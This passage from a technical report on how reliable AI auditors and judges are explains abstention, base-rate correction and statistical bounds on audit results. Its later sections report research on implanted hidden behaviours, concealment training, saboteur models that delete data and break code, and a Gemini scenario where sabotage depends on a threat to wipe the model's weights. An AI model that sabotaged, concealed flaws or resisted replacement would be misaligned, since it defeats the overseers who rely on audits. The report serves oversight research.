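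Such a test needs careful design because many consequences legitimately change how much harm a wrong verdict would do. A judge told that low scores will shut a model down might reasonably require stronger evidence before calling a response unsafe. That would explain some of the leniency in Gupta and colleagues' study, but not why the judges also tended towards leniency when told that high scores would deploy the model to millions of users. A missed unsafe response would then do more harm, so the judges should have become stricter. That result looks more like evasion, although the judges could not abstain and the study measured only their verdicts.

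Suppose B, when forced to give verdicts on the 60 cases it withheld, reports a finding in nearly all of them, but it reported no finding in most of the other 140. B would then be abstaining mainly where it would otherwise have reported a problem. This could be evasion, but it could also result from instructions that require more proof for a finding than for a no finding. Changing the incentive while keeping those instructions the same would help distinguish these explanations.

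If we find neither kind of evidence, we can say only that B abstains on cases it could judge well enough, and that we don't know why. That alone is enough to reject B for work where reviewers have little time.

### No finding where abstention was due

An auditor can also hide uncertainty by giving a verdict. If the evidence can't settle a case and the auditor reports no finding instead of abstaining, the user sees a completed audit and has no reason to start the review that an abstention would have prompted.

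*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* shows that otherwise good judges can fail to abstain on answers they may have misjudged. Ten physicians and nine language models marked answers to medical questions as correct or incorrect, and could abstain if they lacked the expertise to decide. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of the answers to the hardest. The two models whose ratings were closest to the physicians', Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, abstained on none of the 19,000 answers. On the 200 questions that all the physicians rated, these models disagreed with the physicians' consensus on about 12% and 16% of the answers, respectively, without flagging any of those answers for review by abstaining.

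The two models that abstained most, Gemma 3 4B (6.4% of answers) and Qwen3-4B (4.2%), were no better at choosing when to abstain. They agreed least with the physicians, and Qwen3-4B abstained slightly less on the hardest questions than on the easiest. The study recommends risk–coverage curves and a check on whether errors are more common among abstained cases.

The comparison with physicians has limits. The instructions tied abstention to a lack of medical expertise rather than to the chance of error, and a physician may lack expertise in a specialty that a model covers. The physicians also agreed poorly with one another on which questions were hard. The two models may have been right to abstain less often than the physicians did.

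Forced-answer tests can't detect an auditor's failure to abstain when it should, because the auditor has already answered. Testers need cases where abstaining is correct. The over-commitment rate is how often the auditor gives a verdict on those cases. In Ling and colleagues' study, the models chose "true" or "false" on about 15% of the questions whose correct answer was "Unknown", even though they abstained too often on the rest.

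Testers can also make such cases from the auditor's own no-finding reports. They remove the evidence that should have decided each case and run the audit again, but they must first confirm that no remaining clue settles the case. The auditor in the 200-case example reported no finding on 75 cases. If it still reports no finding on 70 of them when the relevant file is missing, most of the original reports probably did not depend on that file. If it abstains on most of them, it at least detects that evidence is missing.

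## Using base rates to interpret findings, no findings and abstentions

A test measures how often an auditor reports a problem when the target is flawed, but a user needs to know how likely a target is to be flawed given what the auditor reported. That likelihood also depends on the base rate, so the same finding from the same auditor can be likely false in one organisation and likely true in another.

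### The chance of a flaw after each output

The auditor in the 200-case example reports a finding on 50% of flawed cases and 5% of clean ones. It reports no finding on 10% and 65%, and abstains on 40% and 30%. Suppose it audits 1,000 targets, of which 2% are flawed:

| Output | Flawed targets | Clean targets | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 10 | 49 | 10 of 59, or 17% |
| No finding | 2 | 637 | 2 of 639, or 0.3% |
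| Abstention | 8 | 294 | 8 of 302, or 2.6% |

Most of the findings are false because clean targets outnumber flawed ones 49 to 1, even though the auditor flags only one clean target in 20.

Bayes' rule gives the same results for any base rate. In its odds form, it is

odds of a flaw after the output = odds before × (share of flawed cases with that output / share of clean cases with that output)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. It is 10 for a finding (50%/5%), 0.15 for a no finding (10%/65%) and 1.33 for an abstention (40%/30%). At a base rate of 2%, the odds before the audit are 1 to 49. A finding raises them to 10 to 49, a probability of 17%.

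| Base rate | After a finding | After no finding | After an abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 53% | 1.7% | 13% |
| 30% | 81% | 6% | 36% |

These figures are uncertain because the auditor raised only 5 false alarms in the test. The 95% interval for the likelihood ratio of a finding runs from about 4 to 24, so at a 2% base rate, the chance of a flaw after a finding could be from about 8% to 33%.

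### Abstention as evidence

An abstention from this auditor slightly raises the chance of a flaw, because the auditor abstains more often on flawed targets. The evidence is weak, though. With 100 flawed and 100 clean targets, the 95% interval for the likelihood ratio runs from about 0.9 to 2.0, so abstention may be unrelated to whether a target is flawed. An abstention would leave the base rate unchanged if an auditor abstained equally often on both kinds of target, and would be mild evidence that the target was clean if it abstained more often on clean ones.

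Even weak evidence from abstentions is a reason to report them separately from no findings. Of the 20 flawed targets in the example, the auditor clears 2 and abstains on 8. A summary that combined all no findings and abstentions as "no problem found" would cover 941 targets, of which 10, or 1.1%, are flawed. That is more than three times the rate among the targets the auditor cleared.

### Changes in the no-finding rate

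If b is the base rate, this auditor's no-finding rate is

0.10b + 0.65(1 − b) = 0.65 − 0.55b

The rate is 64% at a base rate of 2% and 48.5% at a base rate of 30%. A team that saw this drop might suspect that a new prompt or model version had made the auditor stricter, when only the targets had changed.

A steady rate can also hide a change in the auditor. At a 2% base rate, this auditor reports a finding on 5.9% of targets. It would report the same percentage if the base rate rose to 10% and its sensitivity fell from 50% to 14%. The team can distinguish between the two explanations by rerunning the auditor on a fixed set of labelled cases. If it performs as before, a change in the targets is the more likely explanation.

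### Very rare problems

False positives inflate a measured rate most when the problem is very rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to policy-violating content by having a language model label a sample of the content users saw each day. Suppose 0.1% of views go to violating content, and the model catches 90% of it but wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. In 100,000 views, the model would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag about 100. About half of its positives would be false, and the measured rate would be 0.19%, almost double the true one.

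These figures are illustrative because Pinterest keeps its real rates confidential. In the same example, raising sensitivity from 90% to 100% would add 10 correct flags, while halving the false-positive rate would remove 50 wrong ones. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune their prompts to reduce false positives while keeping sensitivity above a minimum. The auditor in the 200-case example has a false-positive rate 50 times higher than the one in the Pinterest example, so at a base rate of 0.1%, only about 1% of its findings would be correct.

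### Recovering the base rate from the finding rate

A team that knows an auditor's error rates can estimate the base rate from how often the auditor reports a finding. Findings come from flawed targets that the auditor catches and clean targets that it wrongly flags:

finding rate = sensitivity × b + false-positive rate × (1 − b)

Solving for b gives

b = (finding rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

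This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2026) applies it to language-model judges.

If the auditor in the 200-case example reports findings on 95 of 1,000 new targets, the estimated base rate is (0.095 − 0.05)/(0.50 − 0.05), or 10%. The auditor would report about 50 findings if every target were clean. Each flawed target adds 0.45 to the expected number, so the 45 extra findings correspond to about 100 flawed targets. For this auditor, the raw finding rate overstates the base rate when fewer than 9.1% of targets are flawed and understates it when more are.

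Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, applied the correction to real data. Agent skills are packages of instructions and code that AI agents load for particular tasks. An automated scanner flagged 26.1% of 31,132 skills for at least one vulnerability. On 200 skills that two security researchers had labelled, it caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137. At those error rates, it would have missed about 1,400 vulnerable skills in the full set and wrongly flagged about 1,300 others. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the corrected base rate was 26.5%, almost the same as the raw rate.

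### An auditor that barely beats chance

The correction divides by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, known as Youden's J. The 200-case auditor has a J of 0.45, so an error of 1 percentage point in the finding rate moves the estimated base rate by 2.2 points. An auditor with a sensitivity of 8% and a false-positive rate of 5% has a J of 0.03. For that auditor, a finding rate of 5.3% implies a base rate of 10%, and a finding rate of 5.9% implies 30%. If J is zero, the finding rate is the same at every base rate, and the correction would divide by zero. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) accordingly states beside its formula that the method requires better-than-random judges.

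Uncertainty in the error rates matters as well. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate variance for the estimate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − b)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + b² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here p is the finding rate on n new targets, f is the false-positive rate measured on m₀ clean cases, and s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ flawed cases. The 200-case auditor's estimate of 10% has a 95% interval of about 0% to 20%. More than three-quarters of the variance comes from measuring the false-positive rate on only 100 clean cases. Auditing a million targets instead of 1,000 would barely narrow the interval, but measuring the same false-positive rate on 1,000 clean cases would narrow it to about 5% to 15%.

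The estimate can also be negative. If this auditor reported findings on 4% of targets, which is below its false-positive rate, the formula would give −2.2%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a paper raise similar points, sets such estimates to zero. A zero obtained this way means only that the finding rate was below the false-positive rate, not that the base rate was measured to be zero, and a report should give the interval with it.

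### Error rates from similar cases

The correction works even when the test and the new targets have different base rates, provided the auditor's sensitivity and false-positive rate stay the same. Half the cases in the 200-case test are flawed, for example, but the correction still works on a population where 2% are flawed. Lee and colleagues regard this as the method's main advantage over alternatives that need the labelled cases to have a similar mix of correct and incorrect answers to the new ones.

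The condition can fail even when the tasks look alike. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two judges mark answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to the same exam questions. On maths, one judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.40 for Gemma's answers and 0.52 for Qwen's. On biology, its J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

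Correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates can therefore be misleading. In one biology comparison, the corrected figures ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. In one of Fiedler's simulations with a weak judge and a 0.3 difference in J between models, the shared correction made the comparison more biased than the judge's raw verdicts did. An audit team that compares two developers' models should measure the auditor's error rates on each model, or at least label enough cases from both to see whether the rates differ.

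Researchers sometimes apply a judge's error rates to a new kind of data without checking that they still hold. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* measured its judge's error rates on pairs of comments that included AI reviews, then applied them to pairs written entirely by people. The assumption that the rates are the same for both is described in the paper as plausible but untested.

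### Abstentions in the correction

The finding rate and the error rates must either all include abstentions in their denominators or all exclude them. In the example with 95 findings in 1,000 targets, the auditor would also report no finding on about 595 and abstain on about 310. Leaving out the abstentions raises the finding rate to 95 of 690, or 13.8%. Correcting that rate with the original sensitivity of 50% and false-positive rate of 5% gives a base rate of 19.5%, almost double the real 10%.

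Leaving abstentions out of every rate avoids that error, but it gives the base rate only among the targets that received a verdict. Sensitivity becomes 50 of 60, the false-positive rate becomes 5 of 70, and the corrected base rate is 8.7%. The base rate is higher, about 13%, among the targets on which the auditor abstained.

A change in how readily the auditor abstains also invalidates the test's error rates. Suppose a new prompt makes it abstain on half the targets it would have flagged before. The finding rate falls from 9.5% to 4.75%, and the corrected base rate falls below zero, although 10% of the targets are still flawed.

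The abstention rate gives a partial check on whether the measured error rates still apply. This auditor abstains on 30% of clean cases and 40% of flawed ones, so its abstention rate on any mix of the two should lie between 30% and 40%, apart from sampling error. If it abstains on 45% of a large batch, its behaviour has changed or the new targets differ from the test cases, and the team should measure the error rates again before correcting anything.

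### A production judge that reported nothing

An auditor with very low sensitivity can clear a badly flawed system. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They generated test conversations in which a customer sends five to nine messages. An automatic quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human review confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

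With a finding rate of zero, the Rogan–Gladen correction can't give a base rate above zero, however many defects exist. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a near-zero rate from such a gate is uninformative about how common defects are. If the gate had flagged 10% of conversations, the correction would at least have suggested a serious undercount, since a sensitivity of 20% with no false positives would imply a base rate of 50%. Zhang and colleagues present such figures only as orders of magnitude, because they had not measured the false-positive rate and had measured sensitivity for recurring types of defect rather than individual conversations.

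The zero came from the way the gate was built. The system also had a language-model judge, which scored each conversation and could add a note about a suspected bug. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote such notes on 125, and the gate failed none of them. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or violated a fixed check, regardless of the judge's scores. The scoring form had no category for errors in the cart or in order confirmation, so the judge filed 113 of its 114 notes about them under "brand voice". A team whose auditor reports nothing should check whether the problems the auditor detects can reach the final report.

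The count of 23 comes mainly from one analyst, and the test conversations over-represent the complicated orders that the gate handles worst. A different count would change the estimate of how much the gate missed, but with a finding rate of zero, the correction would still have no findings to adjust.

### The bound from zero findings

Zero findings can limit the base rate if the auditor's sensitivity is above some known minimum. By the sample-size arithmetic for error-free verdicts, if an auditor reports nothing on n independent targets, the 95% upper bound on its finding rate is

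1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 300 targets the bound is about 1%. The finding rate is at least the sensitivity times the base rate, since false positives can only add to it. Therefore

base rate ≤ upper bound on the finding rate / sensitivity

| Sensitivity | Upper bound on the base rate after no findings in 300 targets |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% |

The gate in the coffee-ordering study caught 0 of 23 known defects. Its sensitivity could therefore be zero, so its lack of findings puts no upper limit on the base rate of defects.

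Sensitivity is an estimate. If an auditor caught 50 of 100 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity has a lower limit of about 40%. Using 40% instead of 50% raises the bound from 2% to 2.5%. The calculation also assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones.

This bound suits auditors that almost never raise false alarms. The auditor in the 200-case example flags 5% of clean targets, so 300 clean targets should produce about 15 findings, and the chance of none is about 1 in 5 million. If that auditor returned only no findings and abstentions on 300 targets, the most likely explanation would be that something had changed since the test. For example, the prompt may differ, or the auditor may not have received the targets.

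*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how many test prompts are needed to detect a rare problem. If a model produces harmful output 0.1% of the time, a test of 313 prompts has a 73% chance of finding no harmful output, and bringing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

A published finding rate of "0%" may have been rounded down. Four findings in 1,000 targets round to 0%, but they are compatible with a finding rate of up to 0.9%, whereas the upper limit for no findings in 1,000 is 0.3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point in a review of evaluation results from AI developers, some of which give a percentage without the number of trials.

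### Repeated audits of one target

Auditing one target 300 times does not give the same bound as auditing 300 targets, because an auditor that can't detect the kind of flaw the target contains will miss it in every run. The 300 results limit the chance that another run on the same target would report something, but they contain almost no information about other targets. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* finds similar differences among the results it reviews. One OpenAI result comes from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counts tasks, each attempted up to 30 times. Neither number of attempts can be treated as a number of independent trials.

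Suppose a team audits 30 targets ten times each and gets no findings. If the correlation between results on the same target is 0.5, the design-effect formula in the section on clean cases reduces the 300 audits to about 55 independent ones. The bound on the finding rate then rises from 1% to 5.3%. At a sensitivity of 50%, the bound on the base rate rises from 2% to about 11%.

The correlation is hard to estimate when every result is the same. A simpler method is to treat the ten runs on each target as one audit, which gives a sample of 30, and measure how often this combined audit catches planted flaws. If it catches 80% of them, no findings in 30 targets puts an upper bound of about 12% on the base rate.

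Related targets, such as 300 versions of one model, raise the same problem. When there are some findings, testers can account for this by resampling whole groups of related results. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within their boundaries, resamples whole tasks to calculate its intervals. Resampling does not help when there are no findings, because every resample also contains none.

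### Where a base rate can come from

The most direct way to estimate the base rate is to have people thoroughly examine a random sample of the real targets. If they find flaws in 20 of 200 targets, the estimated base rate is 10%, plus or minus about 4 percentage points. The team can then try to improve this estimate using the auditor's results on the unlabelled targets.

Prediction-powered inference estimates the base rate by taking the auditor's finding rate on the unlabelled targets and correcting it by the average difference between the human labels and the auditor's findings on the labelled ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this estimate has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples when people label a random subset of the targets. A tuned version, PPI++, gives the auditor's results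 less weight when they predict the human labels poorly.

Their formulas give these margins for the auditor in the 200-case example, with 1,000 targets, a base rate of 10% and human labels on a random 200:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates measured on the same 200 | ±9.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.7 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.8 points |

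This auditor is too weak to add much to 200 human labels, and two of the three ways of using it make the estimate worse. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the labelled cases are not a random sample, for example because testers planted half of the flaws. In that case, prediction-powered inference would apply the average error from a set with the wrong mix of flawed and clean cases.

Random samples work poorly for rare flaws. At a 2% base rate, 200 targets would contain about 4 flawed ones. Dobi and colleagues therefore sample content more often if existing safety models score it as risky, then weight each item to offset its higher chance of selection. An item that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts a tenth as much. Over a year at Pinterest, this raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 in three policy areas. The preference for risky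 items has to be moderate. In a simulation, a very strong preference made the interval almost three times as wide as a moderate one did, because a few heavily weighted items dominated the estimate.

Complaints and incident reports are a poorer source of base rates. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between confirmed user reports and measured rates, and note that users don't report some of the content they seek out. Past incidents can show an auditor that the base rate is above zero, but they leave out flaws nobody has noticed.

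A team without its own data can use a base rate from a similar population. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers that give AI agents access to tools, compared with the 26.1% they report for agent skills. The gap may come from differences in the software, the scanner or the definition of a vulnerability, so a rate taken from another population needs a wide uncertainty range.

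The base rate can change several-fold depending on what counts as a problem. About half of the skills the scanner flagged had only low-severity problems, such as not specifying the version of a software package. High-severity problems appeared in 5.2% of all skills. A figure closer to 5% than to 26% is therefore a better starting point for estimating how often skills are dangerous. The study left out 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared before the analysis. Some may have disappeared because someone discovered they were malicious, so the rate among all skills ever published could be higher.

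Human labels are also an imperfect ground truth. In a check by Zhang and colleagues, two people independently read the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, which would give base rates of 19% and 11%. In 7 of the 8 conversations where they disagreed, one of them had missed a defect. A single reviewer's count is therefore likely to be too low when defects are hard to notice.

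### Reporting a range

Since every source has weaknesses, a report should include a range for the base rate and the method used to set its limits. Liu and colleagues give 23% to 30%, based on a 95% interval of 23.1% to 30.2%. Applying their variance formula to their published counts gives a somewhat wider interval, about 21% to 31%. They deliberately over-represented flagged skills in their labelled sample, which inflates the sensitivity estimate. In that sample, 52 of the 60 flagged skills and 11 of the 140 unflagged ones had vulnerabilities. Weighting these two groups by their shares of the full collection gives a base rate of 28%. This moves the point estimate by less than 2 percentage points, so their range holds up fairly well for the broad definition of a vulnerability.

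Confirmed cases can provide a lower limit on the violation rate that doesn't depend on a judge model. *ScopeBench* does this with violations that a program can verify. A judge model reviews the remaining runs, but it flags too many, so the paper reports the corrected rate only as a sensitivity analysis. Suppose a program confirms violations in 3% of runs and the judge flags 10% of the rest. If every flag is right, the total is 12.7%. If the judge catches 90% of real violations and wrongly flags 5% of runs without one, the corrected total is 8.7%. Publishing all three figures shows readers how much of the estimate depends on the judge.

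The range for the base rate then gives a range for each output. If between 2% and 20% of targets are flawed, the auditor in the 200-case example leaves these chances of a flaw:

| Output | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|
| Finding | 17% to 71% |
| No finding | 0.3% to 3.7% |
| Abstention | 2.6% to 25% |

Whether the range is narrow enough depends on the decision. With the costs used earlier for misses, false alarms and referrals, a user should clear a target when the chance of a flaw is below 5% and report a flaw when it is above 50%. After a no finding, the chance of a flaw is below 5% throughout this range, so the user can clear the target without knowing the base rate more precisely. After a finding, the user should send the target to a reviewer if the base rate is below about 9% and report the flaw if the base rate is higher. Labelling another random sample is worthwhile if it could show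 which side of 9% the base rate is on.

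## When a no-finding report is evidence that a system is clean

A no-finding report is evidence that a system is clean only to the extent that the auditor would have reported the problem if it had been there. At a base rate of 10%, a no finding from an auditor that never raises false alarms leaves a 1.1% chance of a flaw if the auditor catches 90% of flaws, but 8.2% if it catches 20%. When a report doesn't state the auditor's sensitivity for the problem in question, readers can form a rough idea of it by asking four questions in order:

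1. What did the auditor search for?
2. What access and budget did it have?
3. Which planted flaws of that kind has it found in tests?
4. Did the evidence it gathered reach the final report?

One bad answer is enough to make the report weak evidence. If the auditor never looked for the problem, its budget doesn't matter.

### What the auditor searched for

The AuditBench experiments show how much the direction of a search matters. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each of 14 behaviours in four models trained in different ways, making 56 targets. The investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target in every condition and had one extra tool in most. It audited every target 16 times per condition, so each behaviour received 64 audits per condition. An audit succeeded if a judge model matched any of the agent's ten guesses to the implanted behaviour.

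In one condition, the extra tool was a set of 50 Petri conversations with the target, which the agent could read in summary or in full. Petri's default scenarios mostly give the target opportunities for serious sabotage, which few of the 14 behaviours involve. The effect differed by behaviour:

| Implanted behaviour | Found by chatting alone | Found with Petri conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 (94%) | 37 of 64 (58%) |
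| Agreeing with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 (27%) | 41 of 64 (64%) |

Over all behaviours, the Petri conversations lowered the success rate slightly, from 35.5% to 30.9%. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of these agents focused their questions on ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which the other agents almost never raised. An auditor given a hint about sabotage can therefore miss an unrelated flaw it would otherwise have found.

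A no-finding report covers only the scenarios that were tested, and new scenarios can turn up problems that nobody had looked for. Anthropic describes a project in which researchers imagined deployments where an AI agent's failure could do harm, simulated them with Petri and read the transcripts by hand. They published the most concerning behaviours as case studies.

Even closely related tests can give different results. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found no unprompted sabotage of research in any of the models it tested. It also tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4% and Opus 4.6 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. A summary that said just "no sabotage found" would be accurate only for the first test.

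### What access and budget it had

Each AuditBench investigation stopped after the agent had written 25,000 tokens, not counting the output of its tools. A no finding from a search of that length says little about flaws that take longer to find. The choice of tools mattered too:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, operated by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
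| Prefilling, with a second model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a second model writing the inputs | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. All three can draw out information that the target hides in conversation, but they helped only when a second model generated many varied inputs automatically. When the agent had to operate text completion itself, it never used it in two thirds of the runs where it was available. An audit report that lists the auditor's available tools should therefore also include how often the auditor used them.

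Honesty steering changes the target's internal activity to push it towards honest answers. It lowered the agent's success rate because steered targets often admitted to misconduct they hadn't engaged in, and the agent followed these false leads. More access can therefore make a no-finding report less informative.

An auditor also can't find a flaw that leaves no trace in the records it reads. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, give the example of an AI agent that checks invoices and logs the exceptions. If an operator rewrites the log, an auditor that reads only the rewritten log will find nothing wrong, however skilled it is. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose signing each record and registering it with an outside witness, so that later changes can be detected.

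A genuine record may still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that monitors 3,413 public web addresses and excluded 82 of them because it might have read only part of their content. For 74 of the 82, reading stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of the company's software. An auditor that finds nothing in such a record has cleared only the part before the cutoff. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to show whether the reading finished, which population the record came from and what was left out.

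### Which planted flaws it has found

Sensitivity measured on one kind of target may not apply to another. Sheshadri and colleagues implanted behaviours in two ways, training some targets on example conversations that displayed the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained all the targets not to confess. One version used only examples of good concealment, and a tougher version also penalised confessions.

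On average across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest targets and 22.2% of audits of the hardest. The easiest targets had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, while the hardest had learned from conversations and had the tougher concealment training. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

The best tool on one kind of target may be no help on another. Text completion, with a second model writing the inputs, succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the easiest targets. On the hardest targets, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chatting alone, and 9 of the 12 tools lowered it. Text completion probably did well on the easiest targets because they had been trained on documents about the behaviour and tended to reproduce that material when given raw text to continue. A model that developed a flaw by accident in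 ordinary training may not have been trained on any such documents.

Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely, and that their main results come from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. Nobody knows which of the four kinds of target most resembles a future model with a real hidden flaw. A cautious reader would use 22.2% rather than 51.3%, and even 22.2% could be too high.

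An average over behaviours can mislead in the same way. One of the easiest targets was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits by chatting alone, and in 14 of 16 with an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's internal activity in words. A no-finding report from the chat-only auditor would be almost no evidence that this behaviour was absent, although the same auditor found the animal-welfare behaviour 94% of the time.

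A target that can recognise an audit may behave well for as long as the audit lasts, which lowers the auditor's sensitivity.

In AuditBench, an agent succeeded if at least one of its ten guesses was right, so the success rates also differ from the sensitivity of an auditor that is free to report nothing. A user who received the same list would have to investigate all ten guesses without knowing which, if any, were right. If the agent had reported only its best guess, or only guesses it was confident in, its success rate would have been the same or lower.

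Some of the right guesses may also have been luck. "Flatters the user" describes many chatbots, and flattery is one of the 14 behaviours. Running the agent on the original Llama model, as a matched clean control, would show how often its ten guesses include each behaviour when nobody has implanted it. If the agent listed flattery in 40% of those runs, listing it in 90% of audits of the flattering models would be weaker evidence of detection than the 90% alone suggests. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the original model's own quirks, so some guesses scored as wrong may be true.

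### Whether the evidence reached the report

An auditor can see evidence of a flaw and still not report it. One AuditBench behaviour makes the target more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but agents that read them mistook it for sycophancy, and none of their guesses matched the actual behaviour. In longer audits, evidence can also be lost when it is combined with thousands of other results.

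*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the audit Anthropic runs before releasing a model would catch one that sabotages the company. The researchers trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knows about Anthropic's internal work. To produce the training examples, they told the model to sabotage Anthropic, recorded its responses and removed the instruction. The instruction asked for subtle sabotage for two of the saboteurs and as much damage as possible for the third. The saboteurs learned to delete data, break code and give unhelpful answers, mostly in work for Anthropic. The researchers did not train them to evade audits.

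An automated agent based on Petri then audited the three saboteurs and two benign models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to study the results without knowing which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly:

| Model | Sabotage scores clearly raised | Bowman's probability of sabotage |
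|---|---|---|
| Benign, trained on internal knowledge | No | Below 50% |
| Benign, also trained on documents about Claude's constitution | No | Below 50% |
| Subtle instruction, coding and questions | No | Above 97% |
| Subtle instruction, coding and invented documents | No | Above 97% |
| Instruction to do maximum damage | Yes | Above 97% |

The agent's summary report and average scores exposed only the last model, although the agent had also elicited clear sabotage from the other two saboteurs, and even statements that they intended it. The scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged this correctly. The overall summary and averages may have missed it because all five models behaved erratically in many other transcripts.

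An average score can hide such evidence. Suppose 20 of 2,000 transcripts contain sabotage and score 9 out of 10, when they would otherwise have scored 2. The average rises by only 0.07, which could easily be less than the difference between two benign models. A count of transcripts that scored 8 or more would rise by 20.

Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Scores for both sabotage and bizarre behaviour were useful. The production judge described earlier lost evidence at the same stage, because its notes on suspected bugs could not affect the pass rate. A no-finding report should therefore include how many individual results the auditor flagged and who read them, since an average score or a summary can't replace either.

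Someone still needs to review high scores, because benign models can produce alarming transcripts. One of the benign models, acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman could not find further clear examples and kept his probability of a flaw below 50%, but that isn't enough to clear the model. With the costs used earlier, a user should clear a target only if the chance of a flaw is below 5%. Treutlein and colleagues say a real audit would have followed up the remaining warning signs.

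Catching three saboteurs out of three is encouraging but compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 37% (the one-sided 95% bound). Clearing two benign models out of two is even weaker evidence about the false-positive rate. The game also had only one human auditor, who already knew the work well.

Treutlein and colleagues list several ways the test differed from a real audit. Some made the test easier. The saboteurs sometimes also sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the agent more chances to catch them, and their training may have made them unusually willing to state their intentions. Another difference made the test harder, as even the benign models behaved worse than the released Sonnet 4.5. If they had behaved as well, the average scores would have exposed all three saboteurs.

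The larger gap is between overt and hidden sabotage. A model that only did slightly worse work than it could, in ways that looked like honest mistakes, might leave no single incriminating transcript. An auditor would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, and Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do this well. If this kind of audit finds nothing and a person has read the transcripts, an overt saboteur is less likely, but there is little reason to think a hidden one is less likely.

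### When the result is a rate

Some audits measure how often a model misbehaves, so neither "finding" nor "no finding" describes the result well. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) describes an auditing system that Google DeepMind used to test its Gemini models in 17 simulated deployments with incentives for sabotage. The models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of runs. According to the team's summary, *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, the rate rose to up to 8% when the auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour.

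With a 5% cut-off, the ordinary auditor would report no finding and the more aggressive one would report a finding. The average does not show how the misbehaviour is distributed across scenarios. If the rate were 40% in one scenario and zero in sixteen others, the average would be 2.4%, and a user whose deployment resembled the first scenario would need to know about the 40% rate.

Small changes to a scenario can greatly alter the sabotage rate. In one Gram scenario, the model summarises a budget spreadsheet that recommends replacing the model. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. In 100 independent runs, an auditor would almost certainly see sabotage with the sentence, but would have an 82% chance of seeing none without it.

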